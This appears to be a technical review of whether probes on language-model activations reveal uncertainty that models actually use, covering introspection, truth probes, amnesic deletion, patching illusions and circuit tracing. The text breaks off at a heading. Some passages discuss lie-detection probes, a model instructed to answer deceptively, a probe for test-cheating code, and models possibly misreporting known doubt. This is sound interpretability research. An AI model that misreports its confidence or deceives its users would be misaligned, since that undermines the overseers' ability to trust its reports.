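A model's advantage over other models can be much larger when it predicts simple properties of its own output than when it predicts whether its answer will be correct. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to answer hypothetical questions about their own output, such as what the second character of their reply to a given prompt would be, or whether they would choose an even number. They trained a second model on the same records of the first model's behaviour, then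 compared how well the two predicted the first model's behaviour on new tasks. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour with 48.5 percent accuracy, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama's with 31.8 percent. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour with 49.4 percent accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6 percent. When GPT-4o was given more examples of Llama's behaviour, its accuracy levelled off at about 35 percent.

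Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4o again to change its behaviour, without training it further on self-prediction. Its self-predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4 percent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 percent of the time. An outsider's predictions, or a memorised description of the model, would have continued to match the old behaviour.

These results don't carry over directly to P(IK), although Binder and colleagues describe Kadavath's cross-model test as mixed but generally positive. A model could forecast the second character of its reply by working out the reply internally and picking out the letter, which is the mechanism Binder and colleagues suggest. The same process wouldn't tell it whether "1874" is the right birth year, because that depends on the world. At most, the model could learn how strongly it favours "1874", which can already be read from the output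 probability.

The advantage was also limited. Llama could predict whether it would give way when a user questioned its answer with 74.5 percent accuracy, but GPT-4o predicted this about Llama slightly better, at 76.5 percent. When asked to predict a property of a long reply, such as the name of a story's main character, models did no better than always guessing the most common response. Before the fine-tuning, only GPT-4o beat that baseline even on the simple tasks, and only slightly. Consistent with this, Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) found no evidence of such an advantage in 21 open models without this training. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, they found that a model's answers to questions about grammar and word prediction agreed with its own probabilities no better than with those of closely similar models.

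### Stronger baselines for difficulty and entropy

Comparing two answers to the same question removes the effect of difficulty. Kirin did this with a looped model of 2.6 billion parameters, which had to decide whether a statement follows from a few facts and rules. The model answered each question four times, and Kirin read its activations over the first 48 tokens of reasoning, leaving out answers that had already stated a conclusion by then. On the first set of questions, a probe on these activations had an AUROC of 0.758, against 0.515 for the probabilities of the same tokens, which looks like a large signal that the probabilities don't show.

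On a second set of 1,164 questions, Kirin added six facts about each question to the baseline, including the length of the prompt and the number of steps in the proof. The baseline then scored 0.681, the activations 0.683, and the two combined 0.734. The combination's gain over the baseline was 0.053, with a 95 percent interval from −0.006 to 0.109. Most of the activations' apparent lead was gone, and because the interval includes zero, there may be no real gain left.

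The probe did better at comparing answers to the same question. It scored the right answer above the wrong one in 74 percent of 73 held-out pairs, compared with 52 percent for the baseline, so it had detected something besides difficulty. It may have detected how soon the answer would arrive. In the full set of 237 pairs, the wrong answer reached its conclusion before the right one 78 percent of the time. The probe was right on 76 percent of those pairs and on only 52 percent of the rest. A separate language model that Kirin fine-tuned to judge the 48 visible tokens, with no access to activations, did about as well as the probe, so a signal can be independent of difficulty and still be available from the text. The result did not clearly extend to school mathematics, where the probe was right on 53 percent of pairs, or to a sibling of the model, where it was right on 57 percent.

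Output probabilities are also available without a probe, at least to whoever runs the model. *Confidence Without Cause* (Mishra, Sharma and Kumar, 2026) uses them as a baseline for predicting instability instead of error. In one physics problem, the model is given an object's mass and speed and the floor area of the laboratory, and has to find the object's kinetic energy. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 7B gives the right answer, 36 joules, whatever the floor area. But when the area changes from 10 to 80 square metres, the log-probability of that answer falls by 1.03 nats, so its probability falls to about a third of what it was. Mishra and colleagues called a problem sensitive if changing an irrelevant detail could lower the log-probability of the right answer by at least 0.5 nats. They trained a probe to predict, before the model answered, which problems were sensitive.

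The probe's AUROC was 0.760, compared with 0.651 for a classifier that used only the words of the prompt. A classifier fitted to the entropy of the model's next-token distribution reached 0.727, and with 135 problems the difference of 0.033 could easily be noise (the 95 percent interval runs from −0.074 to 0.141). A probe trained to predict correctness did as well as the first probe, at 0.766, partly because problems that make a model unstable also tend to be hard. The first probe still scored 0.738 after the researchers removed the part of its score that the correctness probe explained, so difficulty does not fully account for its performance.

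The same study, by Mishra and colleagues, shows why a control with shuffled labels is needed. The probe scored 0.750 on whole branches of physics that were missing from its training, but this is not evidence of transfer, because probes trained on shuffled labels matched that score too often (p = 0.37).

Their label is sensitivity, so their result does not apply directly to wrong birth years, but their method does. If a probe on birth years only matched a well-fitted function of the output probabilities, the uncertainty it found could already be read from the output. The raw gap between 0.12 and 0.30 could then be due to miscalibration.

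### Recall and truth

A probe might detect a feature of the question, the model's estimate that its answer is correct, or the trace that retrieving a fact leaves in the activations. A strong trace is specific to the model and usually goes with right answers, but it isn't an estimate that the answer is right. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that probes mostly detect this trace.

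Their example is the link between Barack Obama and Chicago, which a model learns from the many texts that mention both. It may use this link to complete "Barack Obama studied in the city of" correctly and "Barack Obama was born in the city of" wrongly. If it has learned nothing about a person, it may just produce a plausible city. Cheang and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B 12,293 prompts of this type. To sort its errors, they blocked attention from the subject's name to later tokens and measured how far the output distribution moved. If it moved more than it did for the average correct answer, they counted the error as associated, meaning that it relied on something the model had learned about the subject. This gave 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. The table shows how well three signals distinguished each group from correct answers.

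| Signal | AUROC on unassociated errors | AUROC on associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token of the prompt | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the subject (Wikipedia page views) | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Page views, which involve no language model, detect unassociated errors almost as well as the probe does. The invented birth year is almost certainly an unassociated error, because the person is obscure. We would expect a probe to give "1874" a low score even if it registered only that the model had little to retrieve.

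Cheang and colleagues conclude that activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, and only incidentally whether what it recalls is true. That seems to describe the pattern correctly, though 0.69 is still well above chance. Their sorting rule also makes associated errors hard to detect, because it selects errors that depend on the subject more than a typical correct answer does, and their probes read the activations before the answer. The bus question from Gekhman and colleagues is a partial counterexample. Answering "BMW" when asked who makes the Volvo B58 looks like a typical associated error, yet a probe that scored each candidate answer still ranked "Volvo Buses" first.

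Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, found that probes trained on a model's answer draw on two sources of information. In 12 models, they trained probes on the tokens of the exact answer, then blocked the flow of information from the key words of the question and checked whether the probe's prediction flipped. It flipped for some answers but hardly changed for others, and for those others it also hardly changed when the researchers deleted the question and had the model process the answer alone. The answers for which the prediction depended on the question tended to concern well-known subjects and were more often right, which fits the idea of a retrieval trace. For obscure subjects, the probe more often relied on the answer's wording, information that another model could presumably use just as well.

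Luo and colleagues also trained probes to identify the source from the activations, and they describe the probes' success as a sign of the model's self-awareness. But a researcher's ability to decode this distinction is no more evidence of self-awareness than the ability to decode a question's difficulty.

### "Still no lie detector" and its replies

Philosophers raised a general version of this worry before most of these experiments. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann trained true-or-false classifiers like Azaria and Mitchell's on affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones, such as a sentence denying that hydrogen's atomic number is 1. Accuracy fell to around chance. A classifier that detected truth should also work on negated statements, so these had detected something that only coincides with truth in affirmative ones.

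Levinstein and Herrmann reported similar failures for contrast-consistent search, a method that Burns, Ye and colleagues introduced in 2022. It uses no labels, and looks for a direction along which the scores of a statement and its negation add up to 1. Truth has that property, but so does being what most people believe, and nothing in the method favors one over the other. Levinstein and Herrmann leave open whether language models have beliefs. They reject the common argument that a network trained only to predict text cannot have any, because keeping track of what is true may be a good way to predict text, but they argue that a probe's accuracy isn't enough to show whether a model has beliefs.

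Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) answered the part of the critique that concerns negation. In *Truth Is Universal*, they model the activation of a statement as

a = μ + τg + τpq.

Here μ is an average, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The vector g is a general truth direction, and q is a direction whose meaning reverses under negation. A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns the direction g + q. Among negated statements, true and false ones differ along g − q, so the probe separates them by an amount proportional to

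(g + q)·(g − q) = |g|² − |q|².

If the two vectors are about equally long, the probe does no better than chance, and if q is longer, the probe ranks the statements backwards. A probe trained on both affirmative and negated statements can isolate g, and one such probe classified simple statements with 94 percent accuracy.

So the failure on negations came at least partly from the training set, and researchers can fix it. The conceptual objection still holds, because better generalisation rules out crude substitutes for truth but not subtler ones, such as how often the training text repeats a claim. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) later proposed, in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, four conditions for an internal state to count as something like a belief. The state should be accurate, coherent (a statement and its negation should not both score high), uniform across subjects,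 and used by the model. Researchers can test the first three conditions with probes alone, but to test use they have to change the state and see whether the answer changes.

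## What it means for a model to use information, and how use is tested

Herrmann and Levinstein's last condition is that the model uses the internal state, and testing this requires a definition of use. A model uses a piece of information for an output if changing that information, and nothing else, changes that output. The definition has to name an output because a language model produces several. Uncertainty about "1874" could affect which year the model prints, whether it prints a year at all, or what number it gives when asked how sure it is. Evidence that uncertainty affects one of these outputs is not evidence that it affects the others.

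A miniature model whose activation has only two numbers makes this concrete. The first number, a, measures support for "1874". The second, u, is a doubt signal, which is 1 on questions the model gets wrong and 0 on questions it gets right. The model prints "1874" with probability

P = σ(a),

where σ is the same function as in a linear probe. On the question about the obscure person the activation is (−0.85, 1), so the output probability is σ(−0.85) = 0.30, as in the running example. When a user asks how sure it is, the miniature model states a confidence of 0.60 − 0.48u, which is 12 percent here and would be 60 percent if u were 0.

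A probe that reads u separates right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 1. Setting u to 0 raises the stated confidence from 12 to 60 percent but leaves the probability of "1874" at 0.30, because the formula for P does not contain u. So the model uses its doubt to state a confidence but not to choose an answer. The probe would have scored the same if the model had used the doubt for both outputs or for neither.

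Real activations can also have a part that carries decodable information but has little effect on the answer. *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (2026) examined models that listen to speech and name the speaker's emotion. Probes could decode the emotion even from the part of the activation outside the directions used to compute the answer scores. Replacing that part with its counterpart from another recording rarely changed the answer. Across ten test conditions, the rate of changed answers was at most 0.021 higher than with a random replacement. Replacing the part used to compute the answer scores changed answers more often than a random replacement in all ten conditions, by 0.018 to 0.363.

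### The decoder's dictum

Neuroscientists faced this problem before language-model researchers did. They often train a linear classifier on brain scans, for example to tell which of two striped patterns a volunteer was looking at, and conclude that the scanned region represents whatever the classifier can distinguish. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, called this assumption the decoder's dictum and argued that it is false.

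There is a reasonable argument for the dictum. Many neuroscientists think that neurons add up the signals they receive in roughly the way a linear classifier does. If a linear classifier can extract a distinction from a region, then a neuron that receives signals from the region could too. Ritchie and colleagues reply that linear classifiers are "informationally greedy", meaning that they exploit any difference between two conditions, whether or not the brain does. For example, most neurons in the visual area V5 respond to the direction of motion, while fewer than half of those in the primary visual cortex, V1, do. Yet in one study a classifier identified motion with 86 percent accuracy from V1 and 65 percent from V5.

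Classifiers can also miss information. Recordings from single neurons in macaques show that some face-processing areas strongly represent whose face the animal sees, but a classifier trained on scans of the same areas failed to detect this. Even when a classifier predicts behaviour, this does not prove that the brain uses the information it decodes, because that information may only correlate with what the brain uses. The same limit applies to probes for correctness, which are meant to predict what a model will get wrong.

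Some of this criticism does not apply to language models. A brain scanner measures blood flow in blocks of tissue more than 2 millimetres across, so a classifier may pick up quirks of the measurement, but researchers can record every number in a language model's activation exactly. A transformer's layers also multiply activations by matrices, so a later layer could read any direction that a linear probe finds, though it may not. Greed is at least as much of a problem in language models, because a classifier can exploit many combinations of the thousands of numbers in an activation.

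Decoding also does not show what form the information takes. In a simulation, *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* recovered the binary representation of numbers from their decimal features, which is possible because one maps systematically to the other. Ritchie and colleagues recommend tying the structure of brain activity to a model of behaviour. In two studies, for instance, people responded faster when their brain activity lay further from a classifier's boundary. Researchers who study language models can test more directly whether information is used, by changing the activation and observing the output.

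### Information that a task does not need

Networks can encode information that is useless for their task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* with networks that had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They trained one network on the roughly 70,000 pairs from a large collection in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Representing tense doesn't help with these pairs because tense never varies. They trained a second network on equally many ordinary pairs, then probed both networks for tense using sentences in the past and the present.

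With one type of network, the probe was 82.8 percent accurate on the network that did not need tense for its task and 82.9 percent accurate on the one that did. Chance was 50 percent. Results were similar for whether the subject or object was singular. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When the networks started from random vectors instead, accuracy fell to 63.1 and 63.8 percent, still above chance and about the same for both.

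In a more tightly controlled test, Ravichander and colleagues had a network judge whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. They inserted the letter c at random into half of the strings. The letter had no bearing on the task, but a probe could tell from the activations, considerably more often than chance, whether a string contained it. Networks with smaller activations kept less of this information.

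These networks were small and not transformers, but the lesson probably applies to language models too. Pretraining encourages a model to represent how rare a name is, because that helps it predict many things besides birth years. A probe trained on birth-year questions would detect that rarity whether or not the model used it to choose "1874".

Transformers also show a gap between the information that can be decoded from them and the information they use. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) found this gap in models trained on balanced bracket sequences, where researchers can calculate every relevant variable exactly. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) studied Chameleon-7B, which handles both text and images. Whether a problem was spatial or logical could be decoded from every layer, but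 interventions had their effect mainly around a single early layer.

A model can also use information that a probe fails to decode. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers that count the objects in an image. In the middle layers, patching the tokens that cover the objects flipped the model's answer, even though probes recovered little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes decoded the count accurately from these tokens, but patching them no longer changed the answer. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that the model does not use the information.

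### Removing a property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed to test use by deleting a property from the activations and checking whether behaviour changes. They train a linear probe with weights w to predict the property, then remove from every activation the part that lies along w:

h′ = h − (w·h / |w|²) w.

In the miniature model, removing the direction w = (0, 1) turns (−0.85, 1) into (−0.85, 0). In a real model, a property is usually spread over many directions, so researchers train a new probe on the changed activations, remove its direction too, and repeat until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common label.

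They applied this to BERT, which predicts words in context. Before any deletion, its predictions were about 94 percent accurate, because in this test BERT could see the word it had to predict. For each property, they also deleted the same number of random directions.

| Deleted property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions deleted | Word accuracy after deletion | After random deletion |
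|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, coarse | 92% (32%) | 264 | 62% | 90% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 94% (86%) | 133 | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% (59%) | 36 | 94% | 94% |
| End of a phrase | 83% (59%) | 22 | 94% | 94% |
| Grammatical relation | 76% (11%) | 738 | 7% | 12% |

BERT's activations contained phrase boundaries, but deleting them did not harm its performance. Deleting parts of speech did a lot of harm, far more than random deletion. Deleting grammatical relations made performance collapse, but this result is the least informative because the deletion removed 738 of the activations' 768 dimensions, and removing 738 at random was nearly as destructive.

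Elazar and colleagues then gave the deleted labels back to the model and retrained its final step. When they restored parts of speech, word accuracy rose to 97 percent, which suggests that the damage came from losing that property. When they restored grammatical relations, accuracy reached only 74 percent, so the deletion had also destroyed other information.

The information a model uses can also depend on the task. When the researchers hid the word from BERT, so that it had to guess from the context, its accuracy was 57.7 percent before any deletion. Deleting information about where phrases start and end lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, respectively, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 points for deleting random directions. The effect is small, but a researcher who tested only visible words would have missed it.

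A deletion can also have no effect because the information survives elsewhere. When Elazar and colleagues deleted part-of-speech information from any one of BERT's first seven layers, in the version with visible words, the accuracy of probes on later layers fell by only 6 to 13 points. The later layers had evidently rebuilt most of that information from what was left.

A variant of the miniature model shows how this can hide real use. Let the answer now depend on doubt, and let u′ be a copy of u at another token position, with

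P = σ(a − max(u, u′)).

If a is 0.15 and both copies are 1, the probability of "1874" is again σ(−0.85) = 0.30. Deleting either u or u′ alone leaves the maximum at 1 and the probability at 0.30. Deleting both raises the probability to σ(0.15) = 0.54. Doubt therefore lowers the probability of the answer by 0.24, but deleting one copy at a time doesn't show this effect. Real networks contain similar backup components. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites work by McGrath and colleagues in which normally inactive components took over when researchers disabled another one.

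### Changes that work for the wrong reason

Steering can produce the opposite mistake. Suppose researchers build a steering vector for the original miniature model, in which the answer depends only on a. They take the average activation on questions the model gets wrong and subtract the average on questions it gets right. The doubt signal differs by 1 between the groups. Support for the answer probably differs too, because the model tends to have less of it on harder questions. If a averages −0.6 on the wrong answers and −0.2 on the right ones, the vector is v = (−0.4, 1). The researchers subtract v to reduce the model's doubt about "1874".

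| Change | Activation | Probability of "1874" |
|---|---|---|
| None | (−0.85, 1) | 0.30 |
| Subtract all of v | (−0.45, 0) | 0.39 |
| Subtract only the part along u | (−0.85, 0) | 0.30 |
| Subtract only the part along a | (−0.45, 1) | 0.39 |

The rise from 0.30 to 0.39 comes entirely from the 0.4 that the intervention added to a, so it does not show that the doubt signal was suppressing the answer.

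Researchers usually guard against such errors by trying random vectors of the same length. This would work in two dimensions, because a random vector would shift a by 0.69 on average, more than v does. In 768 dimensions, a random vector would shift a by only about 0.03, because most of its length would lie in other directions. The steering vector would then shift a about thirteen times as much as the random ones, even though u still does nothing. A comparison with random vectors is necessary but can't rule out this mistake, so researchers also need to split the vector into parts and test them separately.

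In the miniature model, the misleading part of the vector acts through a number that the model normally uses, but Makelov and colleagues showed that a patch can also change the output through a pathway that is normally inactive. Their example is a network that copies its input x by computing three numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputting twice the second plus the third, which equals x. Only the third number carries x to the output, because the first cannot affect the output and the second, which could, is always 0.

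Suppose the input is 1, so that the three numbers are (1, 0, 1), and researchers patch in values from a run on 5, where they are (5, 0, 5). They patch only along the diagonal v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, using

h′ = h + (v·h₅ − v·h) v,

where h₅ is the activation from the run on 5. The difference in brackets is 4/√2, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0) and gives (3, 2, 1). The network now outputs 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, exactly as if the researchers had patched the third number. Patching the first or the second number alone leaves the output at 1. The diagonal patch works because it converts variation in a number that has no effect into a change in a number that never normally varies.

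Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. In their test sentences, Mary and John go to a store, John gives something to someone, and the model should complete the sentence with "Mary". An optimisation procedure found a direction in one multilayer perceptron that seemed to encode which name came first. Patching along it reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7 percent. After the researchers removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the layer's output, the reduction was only 13.5 percent. Patching the entire layer strengthened the preference by 8 percent. The layer compresses 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least three quarters of the 3,072 dimensions have no effect on its output, which gives an optimiser many ways to find misleading directions.

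Patching along a direction in the residual stream worked much better, reducing the model's preference for the correct name by 140.7 percent. A reduction above 100 percent means that the model on average came to prefer the wrong name. The reduction was still 127.5 percent after removing the part of the direction that the relevant attention heads cannot read, and it was 123.6 percent when patching the whole residual stream at that point. These three interventions gave similar results, which is much better evidence that the model uses the direction.

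Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed the optimisation procedure, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They show that a genuine direction can fail the test of removing the ineffective part. Even the third number of the copying network fails it, since without the ineffective part the patch raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5. They also count the patch in the perceptron as a failure to find anything, because it changed the model's preferred name in just 4.2 percent of cases. Makelov and colleagues consider the 46.7 percent shift important because several components often contribute to one signal, so no single component need change the answer.

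Wu and colleagues are right that the test is imperfect, and they regard such directions as facts about the network's geometry worth discovering. But a patch can change a network's output through a pathway that the network did not use without the patch. If a pathway was inactive when the model answered "1874", it did not help produce that answer.

### What a causal test needs

A convincing test therefore compares the chosen direction with random ones and checks each part of it. It also helps to make the same change at neighbouring token positions. If steering the token before the answer has no more effect than steering an arbitrary earlier token, the change may just be disrupting the model.

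Researchers also need to know that their intervention can change the output at all. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) steered a model's activations towards a different candidate answer, with a shift of 0.4 times the activation's length. The check planned in advance was to steer at the position where the model writes its answer, and this changed none of 400 answers. Steering at other positions changed the next token in 20 of 400 cases, but because the planned check had failed, the paper called the experiment uninterpretable and drew no conclusion about whether the model uses the decoded information.

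Interventions should keep activations within their normal range. In the miniature model u is always 0 or 1, so subtracting the steering vector twice would give u = −1, which no question produces. The model's response to that value is weak evidence of how it handles real questions. Copying activations from real runs reduces this risk but does not remove it. In the copying network, a patch between two ordinary runs set the second number to 2, although its normal value is always 0.

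The effect should also be specific. In the variant where the answer depends on doubt, deleting both copies of u raises the probability of the answer on questions where u is 1 and leaves it unchanged where u is 0. An intervention that raised the probability of every answer would more likely have changed something general, such as the value of a.

It helps to test both removing information and restoring it, as *Amnesic Probing* did. Removal shows whether the output depends on the information, unless a copy makes up for the loss, and restoration shows whether the information is enough to bring the behaviour back. A review, *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), describes a related case in which a probe found information that the network used. Researchers trained the probe to detect whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural, then used it to adjust the activations when the network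 chose the wrong form of a verb, and the network's accuracy improved.

### Testing a probe for truth

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) applied several of these safeguards to the general truth direction of Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler. They gave the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B true and false statements, told it to answer deceptively, and recorded whether it output "True" or "False". The truth direction separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98 at layer 20, on the last token before the answer.

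They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a dictionary of 16,384. They ranked the features by how closely each one points along the probe's direction, and again by how much a small change in each would alter the difference between the model's scores for "True" and "False". The top 100 features in the two rankings had only 12 in common, although chance would give fewer than one.

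The researchers then deleted sets of 16 features and counted how many answers changed. They also measured how much each deletion changed the probe's score. The table gives averages over five repetitions.

| Deleted features | Answers that changed | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Closest to the probe's direction | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Greatest influence on the output, by the second ranking | 5.4% | 0.06 |
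| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Chosen by direction and by how active each feature is | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Deleting the features closest to the probe's direction moved the probe's score about three times as much as deleting the features high in both rankings, but changed half as many answers. The size of the intervention doesn't explain the smaller effect on answers, because the first deletion removed 13.9 percent of the activation's length and the second removed 5.7 percent. The model still answered "True" or "False" after every deletion. The ordering also held when Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on one half of the statements and deleted them on the other.

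The title overstates these results. Deleting the whole truth direction changed 18.1 percent of answers, so the model does use it to some extent, though much less than the probe's AUROC of 0.98 might suggest. Intervening on 16 features chosen for their contribution to the probe's score had almost the same effect. Ranking features by direction alone failed, but that method ignores whether a feature is ever active. Copies of the information elsewhere in the model could also account for part of the gap between the 18.1 percent and the probe's AUROC, since the interventions covered only one layer and one token.

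In a test on 800 statements, deleting the features high in both rankings changed 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False". The share of factually correct answers fell from 40 to 33 percent, so the deletion did not make the model more honest. Tiwari and colleagues take the consistent direction as a sign of causal control. The same pattern would also be expected if these features simply add support for the word "True" whatever the statement, and the researchers had chosen them partly for their influence on that word's score.

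Tiwari and colleagues' test of a second probe shows why researchers need to check their tools. They used the same method with Qwen3-8B on a probe that detects programs that cheat on tests. The sparse autoencoder preserved only 26 percent of the probe's score. Deleting features changed about a third of the probe's predictions on the autoencoder's reconstruction but almost none on the real activations, so the researchers drew no causal conclusion.

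Even in the successful experiment, the model was told to deceive and gave only a one-word verdict on a finished statement. A model that answers "1874" has to choose the year itself, so testing whether doubt affects that choice would require changing the doubt before the model selects the year.

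## Whether the uncertainty and the answer come from the same computation

Whether a model uses a signal is a separate question from where the signal comes from. The 0.12 that a probe gives "1874" may come from the same computation that produced the year, or from a separate one that estimates how likely the answer is to be right. A separate estimate would fit the misreport explanation better, because the model would then have something to report besides the answer. If the 0.12 is a by-product of answering, a sincere error is more likely.

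### The shared-circuits hypothesis

A circuit is a set of components, such as attention heads and perceptrons, that together carry out a task. In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed that language models produce uncertainty with the same circuits that answer the question. The rival view is that separate circuits produce the uncertainty. These might refine rough signals from the question-answering circuits or calculate uncertainty on their own, for example from how familiar a name is. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) supports a version of the rival view for the confidence a model states, which it describes as a separate evaluation of how well an answer fits the question.

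Teplica and colleagues tested eight Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 13 billion parameters. The questions came from TriviaQA and WebQuestions, which are open-ended; MMLU and ARC, which are multiple-choice exams; and CounterFact, which asks for simple facts about named subjects. They used the same training target as P(IK), with 32 sampled answers per question, but kept the model frozen and trained a linear probe on the last layer's activation at the last token of the question. They then damaged the models in various ways and checked whether accuracy and the probe's output changed together.

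### Tracing single questions

One of their methods, causal tracing, compares three runs. The clean run processes the question normally. The corrupted run sets the starting vectors of the subject's tokens to zero, which removes the information about whom or what the question is about. The restored run repeats the corruption but copies back one activation from the clean run. If this brings back the right answer, that activation contained information needed to produce it. In every run the researchers recorded m, the probability of the first token of the right answer, and p, the probe's output.

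If the same locations matter for both, a restoration should recover the same fraction of each:

(m_restored − m_corrupted) / (m_clean − m_corrupted) = (p_restored − p_corrupted) / (p_clean − p_corrupted).

Suppose corruption lowers m from 0.80 to 0.10 and p from 0.70 to 0.30. If restoring one activation raises p halfway back, to 0.50, the formula predicts that m will rise to 0.45. R² measures how well such predictions fit across all locations. It is 1 if they fit perfectly, 0 if they do no better than always guessing the average, and negative if they do worse than that.

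R² was above 0.6 in most of the traced cases on CounterFact. In 403 of 414 traces, the fit was better than a version with shuffled locations (p < 0.05). The important locations clustered in the early layers at the subject's tokens and in the late layers at the last token.

The match was only partial, since information about the answer and information about uncertainty often reached the last token through attention heads in different layers. Teplica and colleagues consider these differences small and conclude that the probe draws directly on the question-answering circuits, but the two signals may also take partly separate routes. When the right answer appeared in the question, its probability and the probe's output could even move in opposite directions. For a question about who owns Google Street View, restoring the token "Google" lowered the probability of the right answer below its corrupted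 level but raised the probe's output.

### Removing layers

The researchers also set the output of one attention or perceptron layer at a time to zero. They predicted that accuracy would fall by the absolute change in the average probe output. They report a median R² of 0.33 across 38 combinations of model and question set, and the prediction did better than chance in 36. The 38 individual results they list have a higher median, about 0.5, but range from −0.81 to 0.93, and six are negative.

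Large models often compensate for the loss of a single layer, so in another experiment the researchers removed random sets of layers, giving each layer a one-in-five chance of removal. They then used regression to estimate how much each layer contributed to accuracy and to the probe's output. The two sets of contributions were more similar than expected by chance in 31 of 32 cases. They shared between 6 and 53 percent of their variance, so a layer's importance for the answer is only a rough guide to its importance for the probe.

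A better-than-chance result is easy to get here because, as Teplica and colleagues acknowledge, removing some early or late layers leaves a model unable to write coherent language. That changes both accuracy and probe output a great deal, whether or not the layer has anything to do with uncertainty. For Llama 2 13B on one part of ARC, the ablation R² was 0.84, one of the highest they found, yet the probe's balanced accuracy was 0.501, where guessing scores 0.5. Accuracy and probe output can evidently move together even when the probe hardly separates right answers from wrong ones.

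### What shared components leave open

Some agreement is almost inevitable by design, because the probe's output and the model's next-token probabilities both depend on the same final activation x, and anything that scrambles x is likely to change both. Still, the experiments could have found many layers that mattered a lot for the probe and little for the answer, and they mostly did not. This is decent evidence that the probe's signal depends on the computation that answers the question.

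A shared computation does not imply that any later step uses the signal as a measure of uncertainty. In the miniature model, a probe trained only on *a*, the support for "1874", would predict errors, and damaging whatever computes *a* would change both the probe's output and the answer. But the model uses *a* only to choose an answer, not to estimate whether that answer is right.

Teplica and colleagues probed the output of a transformer's last layer. Only the final normalisation and the unembedding come after that layer, and later tokens cannot attend to its output, so the activation they probed can affect only the probabilities of the next token. The model could use similar information in an earlier layer, but a probe on the last layer cannot show whether it does.

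The tracing experiment also left out the errors that matter most here. It kept only questions where the model gave the first token of the right answer a probability above 0.05, because otherwise there is nothing to restore. The experiment started with 100 questions per model and the results cover 48 to 55, so this rule seems to have removed about half.

One excluded question asked which instrument the jazz musician Terence Blanchard plays. The model gave a wrong answer with high confidence, and the probe also showed little uncertainty. Teplica and colleagues suggest that in such cases the probe may track the computation that produces the model's preferred wrong answer. It would then measure how strongly the model favours an answer, not whether the answer is right. Tracing the probability of the wrong answer would test this. In the "1874" case, by contrast, the probe did show uncertainty about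 the answer. The tracing results provide little evidence about either kind of error.

### The part of an activation that the output layer barely expresses

If a model had an estimate that it did not express, one place to look would be the directions in its activations that have little effect on the output. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, published in November, looked there. The unembedding matrix stretches some directions of an activation and nearly flattens others. They split the activation h at the last token into two parts,

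h = h_top + h_tail,

where h_top lies along the directions that account for 99 percent of the matrix's variance and h_tail is the remainder. In the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 7B, the tail covers only 145 of 3,584 dimensions but holds 22.3 percent of the activation's squared length. In the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B it holds 4.4 percent.

A probe on h_tail alone predicted correctness well, but a probe on the whole activation was barely better than a probe on h_top. The tail's information about correctness is therefore mostly also in h_top, which counts against the idea that a model's doubt sits in a part of the activation that the output layer ignores. Without the comparison with h_top, the result for the tail would have suggested the opposite.

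The output layer turns the information in h_top into token scores rather than an estimate of whether the answer is correct. Liang and colleagues therefore compared probes that received progressively more information. The first used statistics on the meanings of the model's greedy answer and 20 sampled answers. The second added ten statistics of the token probabilities, and the third added the layer-17 activation at the answer's last token. On TriviaQA, adding the activation raised the AUROC from 0.884 to 0.908 for the instruction-tuned Qwen, but by at most 0.005 for the base Qwen and the instruction-tuned Llama.

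Activations helped most on confident errors, which suggests that they contain some information about these errors that the output statistics miss. But the ten statistics leave out most of the detail in the output probabilities, so the full probabilities may also contain this information. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), activations just before the answer predicted correctness no better than the model's calibrated confidence (AUROC 0.59 versus 0.62).

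### Neurons that regulate confidence

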